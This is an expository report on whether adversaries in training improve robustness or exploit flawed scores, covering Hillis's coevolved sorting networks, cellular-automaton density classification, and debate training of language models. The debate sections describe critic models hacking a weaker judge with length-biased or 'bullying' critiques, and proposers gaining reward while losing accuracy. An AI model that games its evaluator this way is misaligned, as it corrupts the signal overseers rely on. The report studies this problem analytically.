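# When adversaries build robustness and when they amplify exploitation of a proxy

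## Two readings of what an adversary does

Many methods for improving a computer program set an opponent against it. The opponent may be a collection of test cases that evolves to make the program fail, a procedure that alters images until a classifier mislabels them, or a team of testers looking for prompts that make a chatbot misbehave. The idea goes back at least to 1990, when W. Daniel Hillis reported that simulated evolution worked better on sorting programs if the test cases evolved too. A recent application is debate, where one AI model proposes an answer, a second model argues against it and a judge decides who wins.

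The opponent's contribution is harder to determine than the method's popularity suggests. The opponent may find loopholes, which then get closed. It may also find whatever the scoring measures badly and pull the whole search toward it.

A school wants a pupil to understand fractions. A tutor writes practice tests, a marker grades them against a printed answer key, and the school pays the tutor for every mark the pupil loses. The pupil is the *candidate*, which in this report is a program, model or strategy that the process should improve. The tutor is the *adversary*, which is whatever the process selects or trains to make the candidate score badly. The marker with the key is the *evaluator*, which scores each encounter between candidate and adversary. Understanding fractions is the *true goal*, and the mark is a *proxy*, a measured score that stands in for that goal.

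The tutor can earn the same pay in two ways. The first is to find the kinds of fraction the pupil cannot do, so that she loses marks until she learns them. The second is to look for misprints in the answer key. The pupil then loses a mark every time she answers a misprinted question correctly, and she can get it back only by learning the misprint.

### Coevolution, self-play and reinforcement learning

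An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of programs, scores each one, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. In *coevolution*, an individual's score depends on other individuals that are also evolving. Competitive versions tend to have one population that takes tests and another that supplies them, according to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), and an advantage for one is a disadvantage for the other. Researchers turn to coevolution when they have no good scoring function. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* defines the field by that lack, and notes that without an explicit measure it is hard to judge whether an algorithm is making progress. *Self-play*, a closely related practice, trains a system against copies or earlier versions of itself.

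In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. For a language model, an action is a piece of text. The reward can come from a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer, or from a *judge*, which is a person or another model that reads and grades the text.

*Reward hacking* means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how the evaluator assigns it, without doing the intended task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Across all possible policies (rules for choosing actions, including rules that involve chance), a proxy and a true reward meet this condition only if one of them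 is constant. Any useful proxy therefore has errors that some policy could exploit, and in practice it matters whether the search reaches them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and true reward are correlated. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. Both definitions matter below because an adversary can corrupt the score without making the candidate worse.

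### The common form

Write $x$ for a candidate, $a$ for a move the adversary can make against it, and $S(x,a)$ for the score the evaluator gives the candidate after that move. Most of these methods aim, more or less closely, at

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\ \min_{a}\ S(x,a).$$

For each candidate, the adversary looks for the move that lowers the score most. The process then selects the candidate with the highest score after that move. In debate, as the research group Arcadia Alignment describes it, this is the answer that survives the strongest critique. However, the designers care about $G(x)$, how well the candidate serves the true goal, and the formula does not include $G$.

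The score can be split into two parts, $S(x,a) = T(x,a) + e(x,a)$, where $T$ is the score a faultless evaluator would have given and $e$ is the actual evaluator's error. An adversary can lower $S$ by finding a move that makes $T$ low, which exposes a real weakness in the candidate, or one that makes $e$ strongly negative, which exploits a weakness in the evaluator. The candidate can likewise raise $T$ by getting better or raise $e$ by getting more persuasive. Each player will tend to exploit the evaluator whenever that is easier.

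If the evaluator is a program that checks whether a list of numbers is in order, $e$ is zero everywhere and only honest routes are open. The remaining problem is search, which is sometimes tractable. *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation* (2022) reports experiments in which a coevolutionary algorithm with suitable settings finds the exact max-min point of a simple mathematical function. Even with a perfect evaluator, though, the designers may not want the candidate with the best worst case, because it may give up a good deal of ordinary performance to survive one rare attack.

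### The robustness reading and the exploitation reading

On the robustness reading, the adversary's attacks make it harder to get a high score without deserving it. In the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton conjecture that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless the designers add something to prevent it. An adversary could serve this purpose, since a polished wrong answer stops earning reward once an opponent points out the error. Opponents that learn alongside the candidate also target its current weaknesses and become harder to beat as it improves, so they can provide a curriculum that nobody had to write, as *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) explains.

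The exploitation reading starts from the adversary's reward, which depends only on a low score. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, both at Google DeepMind, acknowledge this. They want their critic to behave like a "highly motivated defense attorney", they accept that it may lie, and after training they keep only the proposer's first answer. This design is reasonable as long as lies are less effective on the judge than real objections. In their preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic hacked the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

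An adversary can also mislead a search when the evaluator scores every encounter correctly, if those encounters are a poor sample of what the designers care about. In a pursuit game between two robots, the time until the predator touches the prey is easy to measure. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* recounts that in early experiments of this kind, the robots kept improving against their current opponents while getting worse against earlier strategies that later came back. The paper distinguishes local progress (against current opponents) from historical progress (against opponents from earlier generations) and global progress (against all possible opponents). Its own experiments produced global progress in the long run but left some odd gaps. One champion predator, effective in general, spun harmlessly in place when it met a prey that moved back and forth in a particular way.

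Both readings predict that the adversary will lower the candidate's score, so a falling score cannot distinguish them. They differ in what they predict as the adversary gets stronger. On the robustness reading, $G$ of the selected candidate rises, and candidates with higher $G$ still get higher scores. On the exploitation reading, the score stops tracking $G$, and at some point $G$ of the selected candidate levels off or falls.

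Arcadia Alignment ran an experiment that varied the strength of the proposer and the critic separately. For each question it sampled 50 solutions from a language model and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker model judge every pair. It then calculated what happens when the proposer submits the best-scoring of $n$ solutions and the critic uses the most damaging of $m$ critiques. On programming problems, raising $n$ with no critic present increased the proposer's win rate but lowered its true accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Strengthening the critic by raising $m$ made no overall difference distinguishable from sampling noise. This is evidence that an adversary helps, but little evidence that a stronger one helps more. The main results rest on 28 questions, and picking the best of a handful of samples is much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning.

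Reinforcement learning can lead both the proposer and the critic in a debate to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the proposer trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy declined. When a critic joined without a word limit, it soon won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text. The researchers think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the designers restrict the players.

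### A judge, two answers and a critic

An invented example shows how this happens. A judge sees two answers to the same question, one correct and one wrong but polished. The score is the chance that the judge accepts the answer, and the critic receives one minus that score, as in Kenton and colleagues' setup. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth when both answers are equally common. It is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

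| What the judge reads | Correct answer | Polished wrong answer | Winner | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.80 | 0.90 | wrong | −0.14 |
| Answer and accurate critique | 0.75 | 0.30 | correct | 0.45 |
| Answer and bullying critique | 0.20 | 0.20 | neither | 0.00 |
| The same, with the correct answer holding up slightly better | 0.25 | 0.20 | correct | 0.06 |

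Without a critic, the wrong answer wins, and training would teach the proposer to make its answers more polished. An accurate critique barely lowers the correct answer's score but sharply lowers the wrong one's. If the table included only these cases, it would support the robustness reading.

The critic, however, gets more reward for bullying, meaning harsh and confident condemnation regardless of content, than for accurate criticism. Accurate criticism brings it 0.25 against the correct answer and 0.70 against the wrong one, while bullying brings 0.80 against either. A critic free to bully will learn to do it, and the minimum in the max-min formula is then 0.20 for both answers. The proposer's reward no longer depends on being right, so the training signal vanishes, even though the critic can find errors as well as before.

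In the last row, the bullied correct answer scores 0.25, so the judge now rejects three correct answers in four. The correct answer still scores higher than the wrong one, so a proposer that trains on this signal can keep improving, though slowly. With bullying, the judge must vote about 560 times on each answer to make the gap between the two scores twice its standard error, compared with about eight times with the accurate critique.

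Suppose the training still works, and the share of the candidate's answers that are correct rises from 50% to 90%. The judge still accepts 25% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Its accuracy then falls from 52.5% to 30.5% even though the candidate has improved, because most of the answers are now correct and the judge is worse at judging correct answers than wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case in a concurrent experiment, where the proposer's accuracy increased while the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Kenton and colleagues count it because they define hacking as a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. *Correlated Proxies* uses a standard that would exclude it, since the proposer ended up better than it began. Arcadia Alignment points out that the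 proposer's accuracy can rise even if the judge's does not, provided the judge's signal is informative on average. Still, a margin of 0.05 leaves little room for the critic to get better at misleading the judge.

### Four questions

Which reading fits a given method depends mostly on the arrangements around the adversary. Four questions bring them out.

1. Does anything check the adversary's success against ground truth, meaning an independent test of whether an output is correct, such as a reference answer or a known label? If so, a false accusation earns nothing and bullying disappears from the table. It matters where the check sits. Kenton and colleagues had reference answers to all their problems but, in the debate runs, used them only to measure results. Their critic could therefore profit from a false charge, and the authors could see it happen.

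2. How wide and varied is the adversary's reach? A narrow one teaches the candidate to beat a few opponents. The survey *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) lists the usual results in coevolution: individuals that beat some opponents and neglect the rest, abilities that evolve away again, and cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Old and varied opponents are the standard remedy. With a fallible judge, however, a wider reach also takes in more ways of fooling the judge, which is why a word limit on the critic can help.

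3. Does the adversary stay at a level where its attacks are informative? Opponents that are too weak give no reason to adapt, and against opponents that are too strong every candidate fails alike. Coevolution researchers call this disengagement. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, warn that populations drift at random while it lasts, so that near-optimal ones are likely to degenerate. They found that holding the stronger side back reduces the damage. The bullying critique with its two scores of 0.20 is a case of the same thing.

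4. When the adversary finds a flaw, what does the process repair: the candidate, the evaluator or nothing? Many methods use a *frozen evaluator*, one that the designers do not update while candidate and adversary train, and then only the players can change. A tutor who finds a misprint has done the school a service if someone corrects the key. If nobody does, the pupil loses the mark again next week, or she learns the wrong answer.

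## Sorting networks evolved against test cases

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, ran one of the earliest experiments of this kind. He evolved small sorting programs, the candidates, together with the lists of numbers that tested them, the adversary. The evaluator made no errors because it only had to check whether a program's output was in order.

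### How a sorting network works

A sorting network makes the same comparisons in the same order whatever numbers it receives. A diagram of the network places the numbers on parallel wires, with wire 1 at the top. Each step, called an *exchange*, compares the numbers on two wires and swaps them if the larger one is on the upper wire. Because the comparisons are fixed, such networks suit hardware and parallel processors. *SAT encodings for sorting networks, single-exception sorting networks and ε-halvers* (Fonollosa, 2018) lists uses from graphics chips to computing on encrypted data. Fewer exchanges require less hardware or computation, so designers look for the smallest network that sorts every input.

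A network with three wires needs three exchanges to sort every input. One correct network compares wires 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Starting from 3, 2, 1 (top to bottom), it produces 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. Without the last exchange it would still sort four of the six possible orders, but 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1 would both come out as 2, 1, 3.

The *0-1 principle* is that a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s sorts every sequence of numbers, so proving a network correct doesn't require trying every order. If a network leaves some number above a smaller one, we can replace that number and every number at least as large with 1, and the rest with 0. An exchange depends only on order, so the 1s end up where the large numbers did, with a 1 above a 0. Every input that the network fails to sort therefore gives a sequence of 0s and 1s that it also fails to sort.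 The shortened network's two failures both become 1, 1, 0, the only one of the eight possible sequences of 0s and 1s that it fails to sort.

Sixteen wires allow about 21 trillion input orders but only $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ sequences of 0s and 1s. A computer can easily try all these sequences on one network. Hillis's population had 65,536 networks, so trying every sequence on each would have taken more than four billion tests per generation. He scored the networks on samples instead.

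A sample of test cases can miss rare failures. Fonollosa calculated that with 5, 7 or 9 wires, a network that fails on exactly one sequence can be one exchange smaller than any correct network. A search for small networks can therefore favour ones that are almost correct. On 16 wires, a network that fails on one sequence would pass 99.998% of all tests, and a sample of 1,000 random tests would miss the failure about 98% of the time.

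### Hillis's experiment

Bose and Nelson built a 16-wire sorting network with 65 exchanges in 1962 and conjectured that no smaller one existed. Others reached 63 in 1964, and in 1969 Shapiro found one with 62 and Green one with 60. Green's was still the smallest known in 2015, according to *Sorting Networks* (2015), but a smaller one may exist. Harder (2020), in *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels*, proved that 12 wires need 39 exchanges. He also cites Van Voorhis's rule that the minimum for $n$ wires exceeds the minimum for $n-1$ by at least $\log_2 n$, rounded up. Each wire from the 13th to the 16th therefore adds at least four exchanges, so a 16-wire network needs at least 55.

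Hillis searched among short lists of exchanges for those that sorted best, rather than trying to shorten correct networks, because almost any random change to a correct network breaks it. Each individual carried two copies of a 60-place list, like paired chromosomes. The network used one exchange where the copies agreed and both where they differed, so it had between 60 and 120 exchanges. The lower limit matched Green's record, and allowing more exchanges let evolution pass through longer networks on the way to shorter ones. Hillis started every individual with the 32 exchanges that open most of the smallest known networks and filled the remaining places at random.

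A network's score was the share of tests it sorted, estimated on a random sample of inputs. The score did not count exchanges, but selection still favored short networks indirectly. When an individual's two copies differed, its offspring often lacked a crucial exchange, so successful lineages tended to have matching copies and hence fewer exchanges.

Each of the 65,536 networks occupied one cell of a grid. In each generation, the better-scoring half bred with near neighbours by splicing their lists together, with about one mutation per thousand sites. Typically, one solution or a few equally good ones appeared early and spread until each filled its own region of the grid, and then progress stopped. In runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 exchanges, as many as Bose and Nelson's.

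Hillis then let the tests evolve too. He put a second population, which he called parasites, on the same grid. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test cases. A network's score now depended on the parasite in its own cell, and the parasite earned a point for each of its tests that the network failed. Parasites bred by the same rules as networks. The best network from these runs had 61 exchanges, one more than Green's.

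### Two explanations and several doubts

Hillis gives two reasons for the improvement. One is that evolving tests help the networks escape local optima, which are solutions that every small change makes worse. When many networks share a flaw, tests that expose it score well and multiply. The common networks then lose their advantage, and different ones can spread. Hillis's populations tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations under a fixed scoring rule, but he saw no such tendency with evolving tests, even after tens of thousands of generations.

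His other reason is that evolved tests remain useful for comparing networks. After the first few generations, nearly all viable networks sorted most of the random tests, so the results showed little about which network was better. Parasites that every network can sort leave few descendants, so a handful of tests per network was enough, and each generation needed less computing.

Both explanations are plausible, but the paper contains little evidence that would test them. Hillis calls his results "preliminary" and writes that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he doesn't give the number of runs, an average or a measure of spread. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* criticizes his observations for seeming intuitive and loose. More seriously, the paper lacks a control that would show how much of the gain came from having an opponent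 and how much from new tests. Hillis also tried changing the tests over time and from place to place, but he describes only the evolved tests in detail because they gave the most interesting results.

The ready-made opening matters less for the comparison, since nothing in the paper suggests that only one set of runs had it. But with that opening supplied, evolution had to find only about 29 of the 61 exchanges.

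In *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) ran a more careful version on a much smaller scale. He evolved 45-exchange networks for 13 wires from random starts, with 30 runs per condition and populations of 25 to 225. He measured progress by testing the networks on every sequence of 0s and 1s, but did not use the results to guide evolution. Each parasite held 40 lists. When networks could meet parasites from anywhere in the population, parasites rewarded for every failure they caused produced no better networks than random lists did in populations below 100. Cartlidge attributes this to disengagement, because hard lists are much easier to find at the start than good sorters.

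Cartlidge had more success with parasites that had a milder incentive, for instance one that gave the highest reward to parasites with half as many successes as the top scorer. Without a grid, this advantage shrank as populations grew, which may explain why Hillis did well with full-strength parasites in a population about 290 times larger than Cartlidge's largest. With a grid, the milder parasites stayed ahead at every population size. There, the same lineages of networks and parasites met generation after generation, and Cartlidge thinks the full-strength parasites came to specialize in their neighbours' quirks. He describes his results as suggestive, not conclusive.

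Other evidence suggests that a grid can help. *The role of Speciation in Spatial* describes a model in which hosts had to process problems that parasites posed. In one version the researchers scattered both populations at random between generations, and in the other they left the spatial patterns alone. The hosts ended up processing every parasite correctly only in the undisturbed version, where both populations had split into distinct species. Hillis used a grid both with and without parasites, so the grid alone cannot account for the drop from 65 exchanges to 61. His parasites may still have needed the grid to stay varied.

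### Parasites and diversity in digital organisms

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment on digital organisms that comes closer to supplying the controls Hillis left out, though on a different problem. The experiment used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. A host program obtains resources by computing a logic function, such as NOT or AND. A parasite can infect any host with which it shares at least one function, and then takes 80% of the host's processor time. The researchers measured a function's complexity by the number of NAND operations it requires, from one for NOT to five for EQU, which tests whether two inputs are equal. Hosts received no extra reward for harder functions.

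EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. A host escapes its parasites by switching to a function they lack. According to Zaman and colleagues, hosts had to keep finding new functions because the parasite population had a kind of memory. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, including ones that hosts had abandoned, so hosts could not escape by returning to old functions. The new ones were usually harder. Without this memory, both sides could have cycled indefinitely through the same few easy functions. A simple arms race does not explain the result, because a complex function gives no general protection against parasites that perform simpler ones.

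The researchers tested this by removing the diversity. They picked a single host mutant that could resist the current parasite, then a single parasite mutant that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. The resulting hosts did not differ significantly in complexity from hosts that had evolved without parasites.

Two further treatments kept the parasites diverse but stopped them from responding to the hosts. One used a fixed mix of parasites from halfway through an earlier run, and the other replayed the changes in the parasite population from an earlier run. Hosts became more complex under both treatments than without parasites, but less complex than under real coevolution. The replay is close to the comparison missing from Hillis's paper, though its result may be specific to Avida.

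However, the parasites selected for hosts they could not yet infect, whether or not those hosts were more complex. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts that already performed EQU, parasites at first drove complexity down, because hosts could escape by performing simpler functions instead. Complexity levelled off only once these easy escapes had run out, though it remained higher than in populations without parasites. In sorting networks, escape is more closely tied to improvement, because a network can escape a test only by sorting it.

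### What exact scoring does and does not prevent

A test case cannot mislead the evaluator, because arithmetic determines the correct order. The evaluator's error $e$ is therefore zero, and each point a parasite wins reflects a real defect in a network. This makes Hillis's experiment the clearest case for the robustness reading. His statistics are weak, but the argument that his parasites could not exploit the evaluator does not depend on how many runs he made.

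When designers can count all of a network's failures exactly, they don't need an adversary, because they can use that count to guide the search. *Infinity Machine* describes an AI agent's attempt to shorten a 31-wire network from 180 exchanges to 179.

In the run reported in *Infinity Machine* (2026), the agent fixed the first 60 exchanges, which reduced more than two billion possible inputs to 28,024 unsorted patterns that could reach the rest of the network. It then searched for the remaining 119 exchanges by reducing the number of patterns left unsorted, but found no improvement. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) targeted the number of parallel layers instead, and cut the best known figure for 27 and 28 wires from 14 to 13. The paper credits a restriction to symmetric networks and a careful choice of opening layers, neither of which involves an adversary. Hillis used parasites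 to find informative tests because running every test on every network took too much computation.

Even correct scores can be misleading, because each network meets only a few current tests. In the three-wire example, the shortened network, A, compares wires 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, and fails only on 1, 1, 0. Its mirror image, B, compares wires 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, and fails only on 1, 0, 0. While A is common, copies of the test 1, 1, 0 multiply, and B takes over because it sorts that sequence. The tests then shift to 1, 0, 0, and A returns. Each network in turn scores perfectly against the current tests, but neither sorts more than seven of the eight sequences. A parasite that holds both tests ends the cycle, because A and B each fail one of them and only a network with a third exchange passes both.

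Researchers have since deliberately added such memory. One method, the *hall of fame*, keeps the best parasite of every generation and tests new hosts against these as well as against current parasites. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* describes a drawback reported in later work on robots. As the archive grows, selection favours success against old opponents over success against present ones. Hillis describes no archive, but his grid may have provided some of this memory, since a test that died out in one area could survive in another. Exact scoring does not stop tests from becoming too hard to be informative either, a problem that also arose with cellular automata.

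Running all 65,536 tests is the final safeguard in Hillis's problem, since it would expose any network that could no longer pass an earlier test. Cartlidge writes that Hillis ran the full set on the best network of each generation to monitor progress, although Hillis mentions only that exhaustive testing is possible. Each additional wire doubles the number of tests. A general shortcut is unlikely, because checking whether a network sorts every input is coNP-complete, and nobody knows a fast method for any coNP-complete problem. Fonollosa notes that the proof of coNP-completeness relies on networks that fail on exactly one sequence.

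## Cellular automata evolved against hard inputs

Hillis could, in principle, have run every test on his final sorting network. Nobody can do that in the density classification task, and no known candidate would pass every test. The evaluator still makes no errors, because it only has to count 1s, but the choice of tests matters more than it did for sorting networks.

A *cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all update simultaneously by the same rule. A cell's next value depends only on its own present value and those of nearby cells, so information about the rest of the row has to travel from cell to cell. The task is to find a rule that turns the whole row into 1s if it began with more 1s than 0s, and into 0s otherwise.

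Pagie and Mitchell (2002), in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, use the standard version, a ring of 149 cells in which each cell sees itself and three neighbours on either side. A rule lists 128 outputs, one for each possible seven-cell pattern. The rule has 320 steps to make the ring uniform, and a ring that stays mixed counts as an error. There are about $7 \times 10^{44}$ possible inputs.

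Fletcher (2010) tells his students in *Exploring Complexity In Science and Technology* that having each cell copy the majority of its neighborhood does not work. Four adjacent 1s in a row of 0s would stay there forever, because the seven-cell neighborhood of each 1 contains all four 1s.

### One rule on eleven cells

A smaller invented rule shows what tends to go wrong. On a ring of eleven cells, each cell sees itself and two neighbours on each side. It becomes 1 if any two adjacent cells among those five are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

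| Step | Start with six 1s | Start with two 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 5 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |

The first answer is correct and the second is wrong. The two rows are identical after one step, so no later step can distinguish them. Six 1s cannot fit on the ring without two of them touching, so the rule gets all 1,024 inputs with a majority of 1s right. Of the 1,024 inputs with a majority of 0s, it gets only the 199 with no two 1s adjacent right, so its overall accuracy is about 60%.

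Inputs with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s are the hardest. Changing one of the 149 cells can reverse the correct answer, yet it leaves the neighborhoods of 142 cells unchanged. To measure a rule's accuracy on such inputs, researchers set each cell to 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. In about 95% of the resulting rows, the number of 1s is between 63 and 86.

Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no rule of this kind is right on inputs of every length. One argument starts from the fact that a perfect rule can never reverse the majority in a single step, since it would then settle on the wrong answer. A long row can have one solid block of 1s, many isolated 1s among the remaining 0s, and a bare majority of 1s overall. If the rule deletes isolated 1s, it deletes all of them at once, while the block changes only near its ends, so with enough isolated 1s the majority flips. If the rule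 turns an isolated 1 into several, a row with a bare majority of 0s flips the other way. A perfect rule must therefore turn an isolated 1 into exactly one 1 at every step, but then a row that starts with a single 1 never becomes all 0s. The proof does not limit accuracy on rows of 149 cells.

Pagie and Mitchell describe three strategies that evolution finds. *Default* rules always give the same answer and are right about half the time. *Block-expanding* rules work like the one in the table, though they usually need a block of seven or more, and reach accuracies between 0.55 and 0.72. *Particle* rules reach 0.72 or more. They divide the row into patterned regions with moving boundaries. The order in which the boundaries collide depends on how long the regions were, so a collision can show whether a region of 1s was longer than the neighboring region of 0s.

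### Hard inputs and informative inputs

The simplest adversary is a population of inputs, each of which scores when a rule misclassifies it. In most early experiments, this led to the same kind of cycling as with the two three-wire networks, here between rules that always answer 0 and rules that always answer 1. Researchers call this *Red Queen dynamics*. *Coevolving Cellular Automata* (Paredis, 1997) studied the problem and, by Pagie and Mitchell's account, avoided it by replacing the evolved inputs with random ones, in effect removing the adversary. *Information integration and red queen dynamics in coevolutionary optimization* (Pagie and Hogeweg, 2001) kept the adversary and put both populations on a grid. Good classifiers evolved there, but mixing the populations globally brought the cycling back.

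Rewarding failure also favours inputs close to an even split, where there is little to learn. The figures below are invented.

| 1s among 149 cells | Weaker rule correct | Stronger rule correct | Average failure rate | Gap between rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| 74 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

An adversary rewarded for failures will choose inputs with 74 1s. Both rules are then close to guessing, and luck mostly decides which leaves more offspring. Inputs with 60 1s cause far fewer failures but separate the rules much better. A test is informative if better candidates are more likely to pass it. A test that candidates often fail can be uninformative even when their scores vary a good deal, since a population of guessers also produces varied scores.

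In *Coevolutionary Learning*, Juillé and Pollack (1998) tried to build what they called an "ideal" trainer, which keeps candidates improving by giving them problems suited to their current level. They limited the selection of inputs according to what the current rules could handle, so that an input was not rewarded merely for being too hard for every rule. As the rules improved, selection rewarded harder inputs. Their best rule had an accuracy of about 0.86. Ferreira's *Discovery of the Boolean Functions to the Best Density-Classification Rules* reported that their two best rules were still the best known in 2002. Wolz and de Oliveira's *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces* later reported a few thousand rules better than the best then known.

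Juillé and Pollack attributed their results to coevolution, but their system also used *resource sharing*, which splits the credit for each input among all the rules that solve it. A rule therefore earns more for solving inputs that most other rules fail to solve. In *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata*, Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield (2000) separated the effects of the two techniques by repeating the experiment with the same settings, 50 runs at a time.

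| Method | Runs reaching 0.70 | Runs reaching 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution on random inputs | 29% | 6% |
| With resource sharing | 43% | 10% |
| With resource sharing and coevolution | 47% | 27% |

Werfel and colleagues conclude that resource sharing is the key technique, but their figures only partly support this. With so few runs, chance could easily account for the rise from 29% to 43%, and most of the improvement at the 0.80 threshold came when they added coevolution. They also did not run Juillé and Pollack's trainer without resource sharing. They ruled this out because a somewhat different version of coevolution had failed on its own in earlier work, but that version may have lacked the limit on hard inputs. Their best rule scored 0.826, so none of their runs reached 0.86.

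### Pagie and Mitchell's comparison

Pagie and Mitchell used a grid instead of resource sharing. Each cell of a 30-by-30 grid held one rule and one input. They scored each rule on the inputs in its own cell and the eight surrounding cells, but scored each input only against the rule in its own cell. An input scored zero if the rule classified it correctly. Otherwise its score was the distance between its share of 1s and one half, so a misclassified easy input scored higher than a misclassified hard one. In the invented table, this score averages about 0.017 for inputs with 60 1s and 0.002 for inputs with 74. This correction is fixed and relies on knowing in advance which inputs are hard, whereas Juillé and Pollack's limit changed with the rules' ability.

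For comparison, they evolved rules on the same grid against fresh random inputs in every generation, with every share of 1s equally likely. They ran each version 100 times for 5,000 generations. Particle rules appeared in 86 runs with coevolution and in two without it.

The random inputs were mostly easy. Only about one in six had between 63 and 86 ones, the range that contains nearly all the inputs used to measure accuracy. Coevolution might therefore have done better just by supplying harder inputs. A third version tested this by evolving only each input's share of ones and drawing a new random string with that share each generation. The adversary could then adjust the difficulty but not build patterns. Particle rules appeared in 23 of 100 runs. Adjusting the difficulty evidently helped, but much less than the patterns did.

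The patterns were mostly aimed at block-expanding rules. A row with few 1s can still have several of them in one block, which a block-expanding rule will then spread over the whole ring, as in the second column of the eleven-cell example. Pagie and Mitchell call these *deceptive blocks*. They counted a block of seven or more equal digits as deceptive if fewer than 1% of random rows with the same share of 1s would contain such a block. In the evolutionary run they plot, deceptive blocks were much more common than expected by chance while block-expanding rules were in the lead. Block-expanding rules do quite well on random inputs when every share of 1s is equally likely, so without the adversary there was little selection pressure to replace them.

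The same pressure continued after particle rules had appeared. Pagie and Mitchell compared the rules' accuracy on evolved inputs with their accuracy on random inputs containing equally many 1s. The rules did worse on the evolved inputs from the block-expanding period onward. Pagie and Mitchell also tested five particle rules from the end of the run on inputs from earlier generations. These rules did better on inputs from the block-expanding period than on the matching random ones. They apparently used deceptive blocks as a clue to the right answer, a clue that depends on how the adversary builds its inputs and is of little use on ordinary ones. The same five rules did much worse on evolved inputs from the particle period than on random ones.

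This may have made the winning rules less general. Across the runs that found particle rules, the best accuracy averaged 0.76 with full coevolution and 0.80 when the inputs could not evolve patterns. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the rules in the second group evolved against a more typical sample of inputs.

That comparison is weak because it sets the best rules from 86 runs against the best from only 23. The full adversary may have helped many runs barely succeed that would otherwise have failed, and these would lower its average. If the accuracies followed a bell curve, with standard deviations of 0.04 for the 86 runs and 0.02 for the 23, about 14 of the 86 and 12 of the 23 would have passed 0.80. On that rough estimate, the full adversary did not make excellent rules any rarer. The test on the five late rules is more direct evidence of specialisation, though it comes from a single run.

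### Why spatial coevolution succeeds

In *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning* (2004), a thesis that Mitchell supervised, Williams used a different problem to test several explanations for coevolution's success. Candidates were formulas in two variables that had to match a target surface to within 0.01 at each of 676 points. Each test was a single point, and its reward was the size of the local candidate's error there. Williams ran each of five methods 50 times on a 50-by-50 grid.

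| How the method scored each candidate | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| On nine nearby evolved tests | 78% |
| On all 2,500 evolved tests | 52% |
| On nine random tests | 14% |
| On all 676 points, with resource sharing | 12% |
| On all 676 points, by average error | 0% |

Scoring candidates by their average error at all 676 points uses the true goal as the score, and it never succeeded. Williams takes up Pagie and Hogeweg's earlier explanation that a candidate scored on everything at once has to reduce all its errors together, while one scored on a few tests can master part of the problem and leave the rest for later. But scoring on nine random tests also allows this, and it succeeded in only seven runs.

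Williams had expected diversity among the candidates and tests that target their weaknesses to matter. Resource sharing kept the population diverse but rarely succeeded, so diversity alone does not seem to be enough. However, that version also scored candidates on all the points and gave no credit for near misses, so it differed from coevolution in more than its diversity. The evidence for targeting is stronger. When one kind of formula began to spread, tests gathered on the points where it failed. In the version that scored every candidate on all 2,500 tests, the tests kept returning to points that candidates had stopped getting right. Williams thinks local opponents reduced this forgetting.

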